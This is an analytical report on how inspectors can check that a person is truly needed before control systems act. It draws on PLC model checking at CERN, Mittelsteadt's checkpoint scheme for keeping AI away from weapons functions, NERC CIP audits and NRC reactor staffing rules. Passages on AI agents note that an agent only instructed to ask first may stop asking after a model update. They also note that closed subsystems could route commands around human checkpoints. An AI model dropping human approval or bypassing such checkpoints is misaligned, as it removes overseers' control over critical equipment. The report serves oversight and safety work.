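Engineers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, used a model checker on the system that protects people from the beam of the Super Proton Synchrotron accelerator. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2022) describes a function that decides when the accelerator may switch between beam and access modes, and when the operators' panel releases a key. The function has roughly 6.5 × 10⁹¹ combinations of inputs, so nobody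 could test them all. In 147 seconds, the model checker found a case in which the release of an access key did not follow the specification. The program did not check all the variables it should have, and the engineers corrected it before the system entered service. Another check on the same function failed because the specification itself was missing a variable.

An outside team can do this work, which matters to an inspector. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that verification engineers at CERN checked the access-control program for a new accelerator at GSI, a German research centre. GSI wrote the requirements, and a different team at CERN wrote the program. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which one organisation had trusted another to verify a complete, real safety-critical PLC project.

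One obstacle was that the program used functions whose code the manufacturer hides. The verification team ran such a function in a simulator, recorded how its outputs changed over time, and wrote a replacement that behaved the same way in the simulated situations. One replacement took about 100 lines of code. The original function might still behave differently in situations the team had not simulated. An inspector who suspects the host or its supplier would want the real code, or a human step after the hidden function.

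Across CERN's projects, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found that the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but the written requirement did not describe it properly. Inspectors should therefore write the property that the model checker tests. If the host writes it and leaves out maintenance mode, the model checker may correctly prove that the key is necessary in every other mode, even though software can use maintenance mode to bypass the key.

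Current tools also cannot analyse many programs. Dantas and colleagues' tool gave no wrong verdicts on 241 versions of ladder programs from a public test suite, and it proved 127 of them safe. However, it accepted only 115 of 413 programs from public repositories, because the others used features it does not support. It should reject these, since a proof based on an approximate translation would apply to a different program. The tool also could not prove properties that depend on a longer history of inputs, which may well include a rule that each closing needs a fresh turn of the key.

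A proof about the program also does not cover anything beyond the PLC's output terminal. With the station's original wiring, a model checker could prove that the plant controller never sends a direct close command without the key, even though the breaker would still close through the synchroniser.

### Closed boxes and checkpoints

Hosts may refuse to show an inspector everything, especially when the equipment is military or the software is valuable. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers this problem for treaties that would forbid AI to control certain functions, such as the use of force. Mittelsteadt argues that an inspector needs to see only some of a machine's subsystems. Some experts had argued that the inspector would need all of the machine's software, since any unseen part could hide an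 AI program that controlled the forbidden function.

1. The parties agree which function a person must control and which subsystem carries it out.
2. They make that subsystem a "verification zone", whose code and hardware the inspector may examine.
3. Secret subsystems become "quarantine zones". The inspector does not look inside them and presumes that they contain AI.
4. The designer separates the zones, either by leaving out any physical connection or by forcing all instructions into the verification zone through a checkpoint. The checkpoint is a short piece of software that accepts only certain instructions from certain sources.
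5. The inspector reads the checkpoint's code and traces each permitted instruction back to its source. If it could have come from a quarantine zone, the function fails the inspection. If instructions come only from a transparent source under human control, it passes.

Mittelsteadt's example is a military drone that must not use force without a human in the loop. The subsystem that releases weapons becomes a verification zone, while the fuel management system can stay closed because it plays no part in the decision to use force. The inspector checks the weapons subsystem for AI and then traces its inputs. If a closed subsystem can send instructions to the weapons subsystem, the inspector cannot rule out that AI controls the weapons. Mittelsteadt also allows for mixed "centaur checkpoints", which might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but would stop it from sending the instruction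 to fire.

In the graph, a quarantine zone is a node that the reviewer treats as a possible source of any command its wiring allows it to send. The rule is sensible for any closed box, whether or not it contains AI. With the key contact as the checkpoint, the power station could keep its controller's program, the dispatch link and the synchroniser secret, provided that the inspector could see the contact and everything between it and the coil.

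To support a necessity claim, the proposal would have to require the inspector to trace every command to a human act, not merely to a source without AI. A simple timer contains no AI, so a weapons subsystem that took its instructions from a visible timer could pass as free of AI control even though no person was involved. The trace also has to reach the person, because a command from an operator's workstation has passed through a computer that could have produced it without the operator. The workstation therefore belongs in a quarantine zone unless the inspector can examine it too. A signing token or a hardwired key avoids most of this difficulty.

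Mittelsteadt concedes that most current systems would not fit the scheme. Their subsystems are too interconnected to separate easily, and their designers did not plan for checkpoints, which could slow them down. Opening part of a system to inspectors may also help attackers, and states would need some reason to accept the cost. He expects the changes to arrive gradually, as governments build new equipment. He also assumes that a state with enough will and money could deceive the inspectors, so the aim is to catch cheating in time to respond, or at least to make it risky. (For changes made after the visit, he suggests code hashing and monitoring of electromagnetic emissions.)

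His other suggestion, to look for specialised AI chips, would help little at a power station. He acknowledges that ordinary processors can run AI, and a PLC can close a breaker without any AI.

### Paths that are not in the model

All of these methods examine a model of the plant, so they cannot find a path that the model leaves out. NASA warns that a fault tree is not exhaustive because it covers only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. A reviewer checking whether the human step is necessary makes the same kind of judgement when deciding which devices, operating modes and connections to include in the model.

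In July 1991, the owner of Unit 2 at the Washington Nuclear Plant discovered a danger that its safety analysis had not covered. According to a 1992 notice from the NRC, a fire in the control room could cause short circuits between control wiring and power sources, affecting motor-operated valves that the plant needed for a safe shutdown. Wiring diagrams don't show a connection between two cables that lie next to each other, but current can flow between them if a fire burns away their insulation.

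The generator breaker has the same weakness. If a live wire touches the short length of wire between the key contact and the coil, the breaker can close without the key, no matter where the sources join the circuit. A designer can reduce the risk by having the key open a contact on each side of the coil, so that two separate short circuits would have to happen at once. But a reviewer will recommend this only if they have thought of the short circuit.

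People may know that an analysis is missing a path and still not add it. In its notice, the NRC asked plants to consider the problem but did not require them to act. More than two decades later, the operators of the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts found that they had never addressed it, according to NECN's *Nuclear Power Plant Never Addressed 1992 Safety Advisory*. They posted workers at two locations to watch for fire until they could correct the fault.

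Undocumented connections are even harder to find. If a vendor fitted a modem and nobody recorded it, the graph has no node for it, and each reviewer's chance of finding it in the drawings is zero rather than 0.8.

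## What do NERC CIP audits check, and what do they leave out?

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require North American power companies to identify the computers that run the grid, justify the network connections to them and show their records to outside auditors. If the station with the generator breaker is on that grid, an inspector may find part of the work of tracing its control paths already done. NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approves them or sends them back for changes. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), NERC enforces the standards under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce them independently. NERC delegates much of the monitoring to six regional bodies.

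The standards are meant to keep intruders, malware and careless changes from disturbing the grid. That goal overlaps with showing that a control system cannot act without a person, but much less than a host might suggest by handing over a clean audit report.

### Which computers count

CIP applies only to programmable electronic devices that matter to the bulk electric system, roughly the equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or above. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), a device counts if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes of when it was needed or acted wrongly, harm equipment on which the grid's reliable operation depends. The definition disregards redundancy, so having a spare does not exempt a device.

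At the station, the plant controller clearly counts, since it could shut down the generator in seconds. A programmable synchroniser counts too. A computer that plans next month's maintenance probably does not. The key contact does not count either, because a switch and a length of wire are not programmable. An auditor could therefore check the station against every CIP requirement without looking at the circuit that makes the person necessary.

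CIP-002 requires the owner to rate its systems as high, medium or low impact. A control centre that runs 1,500 megawatts or more of generation within one interconnection (a single synchronised grid) is at least medium impact, and the largest individual power stations meet a similar threshold. A station with one generator of ordinary size would usually be low impact, so its owner would follow a shorter set of rules in CIP-003, and most of the requirements below would not apply. In March 2026 FERC approved a version of CIP-003 that adds password safeguards for remote users and intrusion detection at low-impact sites, but records at these sites are still likely to be fairly sparse.

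### What the owner has to control

CIP-004 covers people who have access to the more important systems. The owner must check each person's identity and background, train them, and authorise their access according to need. At least once every 15 calendar months, the owner must also verify that each account has only the privileges the owner considers necessary. An inspector can use the resulting lists to see who can send a command or edit a program, but the lists don't show whether the control system can act without any of these people.

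CIP-005 requires the owner to draw an electronic perimeter around its systems, permit only the network traffic it has a reason for, and block the rest. Each permitted route should come with a written justification, which helps a reviewer look for bypass paths. But the owner can justify a route that lets a scheduling program close the breaker without a person, if that is how it runs the plant.

CIP-007 covers the security of individual machines. It requires owners to close unneeded ports, assess and apply patches, guard against malware, log security events and control passwords.

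CIP-010 matters most for removal time. It requires a baseline configuration for each system that records its operating system, applications, custom software, open ports and patches. The owner must authorise and document any change from the baseline. For high-impact systems, the owner must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, so an engineer's unrecorded edit could go unnoticed for about five weeks. The standard sets no such interval for medium-impact systems. Owners must assess both kinds for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, though a paper assessment is allowed.

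If an engineer deleted the line of code that requires the key before the breaker closes, the owner would probably have to treat the edit as a change to custom software. That means authorising it, recording it and checking that it had not weakened the security controls. The owner would then comply fully with CIP-010, even though the breaker could now close without a person. If operator approval were only a setting, removing it might not change the baseline at all. An electrician could also bridge the key contact without changing anything the baseline records.

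CIP-013 requires the owner to have a plan for managing supplier risks, including how vendors report security incidents, how they connect remotely and how the owner checks that software is genuine. CIP-005 requires the owner to be able to see when a vendor is connected and to cut the connection. Both standards are relevant to the station's maintenance link, but a supplier may still be able to operate the breaker even when both are met.

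CIP-015, the newest of these standards, requires owners to monitor traffic inside the perimeter as well as at its edge. Ramlatchan (2026) reports in *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability Priorities and Current Focus Areas* that FERC approved it in June 2025 and ordered that it be extended to access-control systems outside the perimeter. The security firm Ampyx Cyber reports in *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* that FERC approved the revised version on 10 August 2026. The standard could help reveal paths missing from the drawings, because recorded traffic may show commands reaching the controller from an unlisted machine.

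### Perimeters made of settings

In March 2026, FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards so that owners can use virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2025) explains that the new CIP-005 no longer prescribes control at a fixed point on the network's border. Owners may instead use software throughout the system to control which communications are allowed, so that security becomes "less topology-based and more policy-based". On such a network, the arrows in the reviewer's graph come from settings rather than cables, so the reviewer will have to read those settings, and an administrator could add a bypass path by changing them.

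The new CIP-010 also loosens the rules on baselines. Owners may keep using them, but they may also authorise certain changes in advance, so that a virtual machine can, for example, receive its patches automatically whenever it starts. NERC's reasoning is sound for security, since a machine that patches itself is safer than one that has to wait for approval, but the change leaves an inspector with fewer fixed records to compare. In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the documents that prove compliance to "differ significantly from current practice".

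The new standards take effect in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but NERC's plan sets it as the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order takes effect. If the order takes effect on 26 May 2026, the standards would start on 1 July. Owners may adopt them as early as six months after the order takes effect, so an inspector should ask which version a site follows.

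### How an audit runs

FERC's staff have audited some companies every year since fiscal year 2016, with NERC and the regional bodies taking part. The auditors first request data, then discuss the answers with the company in online meetings. During virtual and on-site visits, they interview technical experts, managers and the employees who do the work, watch staff demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment in the field. They compare what they hear with policies, e-mails, logs and studies. For some requirements, they check a sample instead of every item.

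Sampling is likely to reveal a widespread problem but can easily miss a single exception. Suppose an auditor examines 20 of a company's 200 controllers, chosen at random. If ten of the 200 have an unrecorded connection, the auditor has about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 10%. A security programme can tolerate a single lapse that it later corrects, but a single bypass path disproves the claim that the control system cannot act without a person. An inspector who borrows CIP's methods should therefore sample the training records but check every route to the breaker.

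The 2025 FERC report found that most of the companies' protections met the mandatory requirements. The first of its three lessons concerns companies that left small generators on local distribution networks out of their totals when categorising a control centre. Auditors found companies running more than 500 such generators, which together could supply over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, enough to affect the grid.

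Another lesson was that companies trusted contractors without checking their work. One had hired a firm to ensure that its firewall rules were current and necessary. The firm did not do this, and unneeded routes stayed open in both directions. Such a route might not lead to an actuator, but a reviewer searching for bypass paths would want to know about it, and nothing in the company's own records indicated the problem.

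In the report's remaining lesson, FERC's staff wrote that the current standards "simply do not contemplate" cloud services, because companies kept their systems on their own premises when NERC first wrote the rules. One company relied on a cloud provider to verify the identity of people logging in to devices inside its perimeter, without a documented agreement on who was responsible for security. If a similar service confirmed that an operator had approved closing a breaker, an inspector would have to treat the service as a closed box that could produce the approval by itself.

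FERC's staff published their next edition on 13 October 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that the auditors found new solar, wind or battery generation running commercially before its owners had assessed its computers under CIP. One company had exceeded the threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC. The auditors also found parent companies or contractors controlling generation for several registered operators from one place. Each operator had rated itself low impact, although the combined generation met the criteria for medium impact. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* lists this "aggregation of control" among the security concerns in NERC's monitoring plan for 2027. It should also worry an inspector, because the host's staff may believe that only they can operate the breaker when someone else's control centre, which is not in their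 drawings, can operate it too.

The edition's other lesson is about AI tools, which FERC's staff found increasingly embedded in networks subject to CIP. Companies generally controlled these tools but managed the access the tools gave in different ways. None of the six lessons in the two editions is about whether an operation needs a person.

In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the CIP standards, 13 of which it rated as serious. It withheld the company's name, but press reports identified Duke Energy. In the penalty notice, NERC blamed weak engagement and accountability among managers, business units that worked in isolation, and a compliance programme detached from day-to-day security. A company with these problems might sincerely but wrongly tell an inspector that its breaker has no bypass path. But the penalty was for failing to protect the systems,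 and a company that protected its systems well would not face a CIP penalty for automating everything.

### When the remote user is an AI agent

CIP-005 sets stricter rules for people who connect remotely than for machines that exchange messages. NERC's current glossary defines "interactive remote access" as "user-initiated access by a person employing a remote access client" or similar technology, and excludes "system-to-system process communications". A technician who logs in from home to inspect the plant controller is using interactive remote access. At high-impact sites, and at medium-impact sites with an outside network connection, the technician must go through an intermediate computer, over an encrypted link, and prove their identity in at least two ways. A dispatch computer that sends the station a new output target every few seconds needs only a permitted route through the perimeter.

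The definition works well as long as only people log in, but an AI agent can also open a remote desktop, read the operator's screens and change a setting, as the technician would. Read literally, the rules for interactive access don't apply when an agent connects by itself in response to a rise in temperature, because the agent isn't a person. They do apply if an engineer opens the session and lets the agent do the typing. Many uses will be less clear. If an engineer tells an agent on Monday to keep the turbine within its limits, and the agent logs in fifty times by Friday, one auditor might decide that the engineer initiated all fifty sessions and another that he initiated none.

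The March 2026 order changed the definition of interactive remote access, which FERC lists among 18 revised terms. NERC says in its petition that the revisions clarify points that had caused trouble under earlier versions, including interactive remote access. But FERC and NERC explain the changes by the needs of virtualisation and past experience with the standards, and neither reason settles how to classify an AI agent.

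The classification matters less to an inspector testing a necessity claim than to a CIP auditor, because a close command has to pass through the key whether it comes from a person's session or from another machine.

There is a fairly strong case that CIP can govern AI agents, because an agent needs an account, a network route and software to run on, and CIP already has rules for all three. NERC says that the standards should not hinder owners from adopting new technology securely, and the revised versions state security objectives partly so that they can apply to unforeseen tools. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treated AI mainly as an aid to operators, but it was guidance and didn't oblige owners to keep an operator in charge. In its 2025 petition, NERC favours flexibility about technology in general and does not give keeping operators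 necessary as a reason for the new standards.

Critics, including Keirsten Brager in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, argue that approval procedures depend on a tool staying roughly the same until its next review. But vendors add features to software that utilities already use, connect it to new data, or replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* notes that a vendor's new model can change a tool's behaviour without altering the CIP-010 baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect the change. The 2025 audit report's doubts about cloud services support the critics, since many AI tools run on computers that the utility can't inspect or keep from changing.

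A 2026 report by FERC staff places AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it calls "super intelligence," under CIP-004, the standard on people and their access. It discusses access that the tools facilitate. This is a sensible way to keep a named employee accountable, but the report creates no new requirement.

Brager and her colleagues seem right that a baseline will not reveal a change in an agent's judgement. That is less alarming if a system outside the agent's control blocks its commands to close a breaker, because a new model behind the same product name still can't close it. An agent that is only trained or instructed to ask first may stop asking after an update.

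### Could an empty site comply?

An owner could probably build a power station that starts, runs and stops without anyone and still pass a CIP audit. CIP-004 would apply to the technicians who visited or logged in, CIP-005 to the station's network links, and CIP-010 to its programs. None of these standards requires a person to start, approve or watch any operation, so the owner would need no exemption for the automatic start-up sequence. Some of the work would get easier, because a site without operators has fewer accounts to review and fewer people to train. (The December 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT does favour a human in the loop, but it is advice.)

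NERC's glossary defines a control centre as one or more facilities "hosting operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid in real time, but this definition does not require anyone to staff them. Read literally, it could even let an owner avoid the 1,500-megawatt criterion for control centres by removing the operators, because a site without personnel would not count as a control centre. A regulator would probably reject that argument, and FERC approved an updated definition in March 2026.

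NERC's standards on operators do require people in grid control rooms. PER-003 requires the organisations that run the transmission network, balance supply with demand and oversee whole regions to staff their real-time operating positions with certified system operators. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre, so software can't hold the post. PER-005 requires training for these operators. An empty grid control room would therefore break NERC's rules, even if its computers met every CIP requirement.

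That changes the conclusion for grid control rooms, but not for the breaker. PER-003 doesn't cover power stations. PER-006 requires training for certain plant staff, but it doesn't require a person to approve each start. Even in a grid control room, PER-003 governs who fills the operating positions. Automatic generation control can adjust power stations all day while a certified operator watches, so the operator's presence supports only an availability claim.

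The TOP standards, which cover transmission operations, leave a similar gap. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a person has to issue it. But TOP-001 does not prohibit a breaker from closing without such an instruction, and the transmission operator's "own actions" can include automatic ones.

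### What a necessity requirement could reuse

A new requirement could begin with evidence that owners of medium- and high-impact systems already keep.

| Existing CIP evidence | Use in checking a necessity claim | What the inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 lists of systems | Programmable devices to put in the graph | Keys, contacts and wiring; an itemised list at low-impact sites |
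| CIP-005 network diagrams and permitted routes | Connections between outside sources and the controller | Connections inside the perimeter; hardwired circuits |
| CIP-004 access lists | Who can send a command or edit the program | Accounts that software uses |
| CIP-010 baselines and change records | Whether the program has changed since the review | Settings; changes to wiring |
| CIP-013 plans and CIP-005 vendor controls | How the supplier connects, and how to cut the connection | Whether the supplier's commands pass through the human step |
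| CIP-015 traffic monitoring | Commands from machines missing from the drawings | Signals that do not use the network |

The requirement could be short. For each critical operation, the owner would have to prove the necessity claim for every operating mode, and again after any change to the control path. The main new document would be a drawing of that path, traced back from the actuator. For the station's breaker, the drawing might be a single page.

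Brager lists changes that should reopen an approval, including any change to the points where a human approves an AI tool's action. She suggests keeping records of the approval process's settings, the approver's role, the exceptions and evidence of each sign-off. The same records would work for a human step that doesn't involve AI. A change to the key's wiring should also trigger a new review, even though CIP-010 doesn't cover it.

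Exceptions would need care, because an owner could otherwise declare that its controller can't wait for a key and offer a written procedure instead. Under the revised CIP standards, an owner whose equipment can't perform a required action may choose its own equally effective alternative. FERC feared that this would end meaningful oversight, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for the exception, to make owners report each use of it, and to send FERC an annual summary.

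The drafters would also have to abandon CIP's impact ratings for this purpose. The ratings concentrate security effort where a failure would most harm the grid, which is reasonable, but a rule may reserve an operation for a person at a station of any size. If the new requirement applied only to medium- and high-impact systems, it would probably not cover the breaker at an ordinary station with one generator.

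## Do nuclear, process-safety and AI rules make a person necessary?

Nuclear regulation comes closer than the CIP standards to requiring a person. At today's US reactors, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and certain equipment may be operated only with an operator's consent. But the NRC wrote most of its rules on manual control so that people could act if automatic systems failed, so those rules support only an availability claim. Newer licensing rules, in force since April 2026, replace the operator's consent with monitoring.

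### Buttons that go round the software

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when its sensors detect danger. These responses are called protective actions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, reactors whose owners applied for a licence on or after 13 May 1999 must meet the engineering standard IEEE 603-1991. Clause 6.2 of the standard requires that operators in the control room be able to start by hand every protective action that the plant starts automatically, as well as any that the designers left to people. It also requires that operators be able to keep the plant safe afterwards.

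The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.62 describes one acceptable way to comply. A draft of its first revision, *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), recommends a manual control for each division (one of the plant's redundant sets of safety equipment). Using it should trigger every action the automatic system would have taken in that division, and those actions should then run to completion. The manual and automatic controls should share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final switching devices and the pumps or valves.

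Keeping them apart guards against common-cause failure. If four redundant computers run the same program, a single mistake in it can disable all four. NRC reviewers use Branch Technical Position 7-19 (BTP 7-19) as guidance on this risk. According to the draft guide, BTP 7-19 calls for displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital safety system and different from it in design. The manual controls should connect downstream of that system's outputs, so the operator's command doesn't pass through software that may have failed.

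At the hypothetical power station, the synchroniser bypassed the key because a contractor had connected it downstream of the key contact. Nuclear designers use the same layout on purpose, with the person downstream of the software. If *A* is a command from the automatic system and *M* is an operator's manual command, the protective action occurs when

*A* or *M*.

The minimal cut sets are {*A*} and {*M*}. The first contains no human act, so the action doesn't need a person. It shouldn't need one, for the same reason that a protective relay shouldn't wait for approval.

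The manual control is not always hardwired either. The draft guide says BTP 7-19 also allows simple, dedicated software-based equipment if it differs from the main system. An inspector who sees a shutdown button therefore still has to trace its wiring.

Some protective actions have no automatic trigger, so the operator may be the only source of the command. A person would then be necessary, but only because the designers built no other path, as with the server-room thermometer. IEEE 603 doesn't forbid the owner from adding one later. The owner would have to assess the change under § 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which lists eight effects that require a licence amendment, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, but doesn't include the loss of a human step. The assessment would lengthen the removal time, but it probably wouldn't stop an owner who could show that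 the automatic version was as safe.

All these rules also concern actions that make a reactor safer. They do not address whether the control system could start the reactor or raise its power by itself.

### Knowledge and consent

The NRC's staffing rules apply to starting a reactor and changing its power. For existing reactors, they are in § 50.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations, within the older licensing rules known as Part 50.

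Under paragraph (i), the licensee may not let anyone but a licensed operator manipulate the controls. "Controls" here means only devices that directly affect the reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. The rule restricts which people may manipulate the controls, but it doesn't make a person necessary, because an automatic system isn't "anyone". Many reactors have long had systems that move control rods automatically to hold a steady temperature. NERC's definition of remote access by "a person" leaves a similar gap for AI agents.

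Paragraph (j) is stronger. It allows other equipment that may affect reactivity or power to be manipulated "only with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. If the hypothetical station were nuclear, its generator breaker would probably be covered, because closing it lets the turbine take up load, which draws more heat from the reactor and can change its power. The law would then require an operator's consent before the breaker closed, which closely matches the station's necessity claim.

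But the duty falls on the licensee, and the breaker can still close in breach of it. Unless a key contact or something similar enforces the consent requirement, it is a written procedure, the weakest of the human steps. Paragraph (j) does give the inspector leverage, because a bypass path that the plant actually uses would be a violation, and the licensee would have to answer for it to the NRC.

The remaining paragraphs mostly require people to be present. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator at the controls throughout operation. At a site with a single reactor, paragraph (m) requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift while the reactor runs. A senior operator must also be at the site during the initial start-up and the approach to power. These people can intervene, but an automatic sequence could still start the reactor while they watched.

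### From consent to monitoring

Part 53 gives owners of new reactors another way to get a licence. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026). NRC (2026) announced it as a way to make licensing advanced reactors "faster, simpler, and more cost-effective" while continuing to put safety first. It is voluntary, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes, and Part 50 remains available. An inspector therefore has to ask which part a plant is licensed under, because the two differ on most of the points that matter for a claim that a person is necessary.

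| Subject | Part 50 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may manipulate the controls | Individually licensed operators | Licensed operators, including a new "generally licensed" kind at some plants |
| Other equipment that may change the reactor's power | Only with the knowledge and consent of an operator at the controls | Only while an operator is monitoring plant conditions |
| Presence during operation | An operator at the controls at all times | Whatever the plant's approved staffing plan requires |
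| Automatic response to outside demand for power | Not allowed | Allowed if a person or an automatic system can refuse |
| Moving fuel in the core | A senior operator supervises directly | A licensed person supervises directly, except when a reactor built for it refuels at power |

The new wording in paragraph (e) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* lets someone manipulate other equipment "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a licensed operator. The operator no longer has to agree to the action or know about it in advance. If the hypothetical station had a Part 53 licence, it would comply if its controller closed the generator breaker while an operator watched the reactor's temperature on a screen.

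A commenter on the draft rule asked whether someone without a licence could order the reactor into a particular state and leave the plant's automation to do the rest. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) said this may be permissible, provided the unlicensed person does not operate anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator is monitoring during any action that may affect reactivity. The operator could intervene, but the automation could proceed without any action from them.

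### Who can refuse the grid?

Paragraph (f) goes further and covers load following. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines this as a plant automatically changing its output to match expected demand, in response to outside instructions or signals. If an operator changes the output by hand after a call from the grid's control room, the NRC treats that as an ordinary change of load.

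K&L Gates says that § 50.54 doesn't currently allow load following, presumably because an outside signal would change the reactor's power without the consent of the operator at the controls. Under Part 53 a plant may do it if at least one of three things can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation or that the equipment can't meet:

- an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the plant's safety case requires;
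- an automated control system;
- a licensed operator.

The options are joined by "or", so a plant that chooses the automated control system doesn't need a person who can refuse the grid's demands. During load following, paragraph (f) also suspends paragraph (e), which requires an operator to monitor plant conditions.

Suppose a dispatch computer signals a 300-megawatt reactor to drop to 240 megawatts overnight and return to full power at six in the morning. The plant's control system checks that both changes are within its limits and makes them. The definition of load following doesn't require a person to originate the signal, so the whole chain, from the demand forecast to the change in the reactor's power, could run without anyone. The claim that the reactor's power level cannot change without a person would be false at this plant in load-following mode, even if it were true in every other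 mode. An inspector who tested the plant only on a day of steady output might not discover this.

Part 53 still gives a person a role in emergencies. A licensee may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but a senior or generally licensed operator must approve the action first. Like the older consent rule, this one depends on staff following it.

### Operators in another place

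The NRC's Part 50 rules are written for a control room with people in it, while Part 53 lets the applicant propose a staffing plan for the NRC to approve. Part 53 divides plants into "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which are designed to deal with accidents without relying on human action, and "interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities", which are all the others.

The rule does not require either class of plant to be staffed continuously. In its response to comments, the NRC says that self-reliant plants "may or may not be continuously staffed", and that the staffing plan determines whether the others are. It changed "plant personnel" to "personnel" in several places because the original phrase might have seemed to exclude operators in remote locations. It also confirmed that one person may hold a licence for several reactors run by the same company, even if they are on different sites.

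Self-reliant plants may use generally licensed reactor operators. These operators hold a general licence by working in a position that requires one and completing an NRC-approved training and examination programme, so they do not apply to the NRC for individual licences. They face no separate medical requirement, and the plant sends the NRC their names once a year. For the proposed rule, the NRC estimated that using them would save a plant about two million dollars. One commenter objected to the new class and wanted to keep individual licences and medical checks, but the NRC replied that these operators would have minimal effect on safety.

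Another commenter pointed out that the draft required operators at self-reliant plants to be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they were, but did not require this for the other class, whose operators might also be off site. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both classes. The requirement supports only an availability claim, because it does not limit what else can command the reactor.

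Part 53 may be most useful to an inspector for the documents it requires. Applicants have to analyse which functions the plant needs and how they divide these between people and machines, and describe how they intend to run the plant. These documents show where the owner expects a person to act, but not whether software could take the same action, so the inspector still has to trace the control path.

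### The regulator's reasons

The NRC's reasoning is consistent, but it concerns safety, whereas an inspector checking a necessity claim wants to know whether the reactor could run with nobody there. In its response to comments, the NRC writes that what matters is not how autonomous a plant is but "whether the operator is relied upon for safe operation". If a reactor would stay safe with nobody there, the NRC sees little reason to require a crew, so such a reactor is more likely to be able to run without one.

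As a way of preventing accidents, this is hard to fault. A reactor that cools itself is safer than one that depends on a tired operator at four in the morning, and the NRC expects many designers to limit the human role through passive features. It was also cautious about software. When a commenter asked it to add "digital software/controls" to the features that could satisfy one of the criteria for self-reliant plants, it refused, because it wanted highly robust protections such as inherent features of the design. (Elsewhere in the same document it leaves applicants free to meet the criteria through automation, so the line is not very sharp.)

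The NRC considered a proposal closer to a necessity rule. A commenter suggested that every shift have a single manager with authority over operations, and that no activity involving the plant take place without that manager's explicit knowledge. The NRC rejected this as overly restrictive. It may have been right, given the variety of designs Part 53 has to cover, but the rejection confirms that keeping a person necessary was not one of its aims.

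Federal law does not make a person necessary. The Atomic Energy Act, as the NRC quotes it, defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a reactor. This definition determines who needs a licence, but it does not require that an individual manipulate the controls.

### The proposals of 2026

Two further proposals follow from a May 2025 presidential order to revise the NRC's regulations wholesale. The first, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would create a Part 57 for very small reactors, producing from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. The NRC expects companies to mass-produce them, sometimes in transportable containers, for sites such as remote communities and military bases. It wants to be able to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application, and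 argues that requirements should match the smaller hazard. The proposal includes a subpart on operator licensing and human factors.

The NRC published this proposal on 1 May 2026 and took comments until 15 June. The presidential order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for a final rule. An inspector at a microreactor should therefore work from the text in force when the plant received its licence, which may differ from the proposal.

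The second proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend Part 50 and its relatives. Its list of major provisions contains no change to operator staffing, so the consent rule in § 50.54(j) would apparently survive. Three of its provisions could still affect manual controls:

- Licensees could ask for alternatives to any requirement in § 50.55a, the section that makes IEEE 603 binding. This would change little for manual initiation, because the existing rule already allows alternatives to IEEE 603 if the NRC authorises them.
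- Applicants could deviate from the General Design Criteria, the broad principles behind the guidance on manual initiation, without a formal exemption.
- Licensees could use calculated risk to show that a change needs no licence amendment. An owner who wanted to automate a manual action might then need only a calculation showing that automation didn't raise the risk by more than a minimal amount.

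The last of these matters most for removal time. People make mistakes, so a risk calculation may well favour the machine. The proposal was open for comment for 45 days after publication. An inspector should check whether its provisions have become final before relying on the older text.

### Switching off a safeguard at a refinery

Refineries and chemical plants use separate safety systems to bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. The main international standard for these systems, IEC 61511, isn't a law, but regulators commonly treat it as good engineering practice. In a gas-fired furnace, for example, if the fuel pressure drops too low, the flame may go out and unburnt gas may collect, so the safety system shuts the fuel valve.

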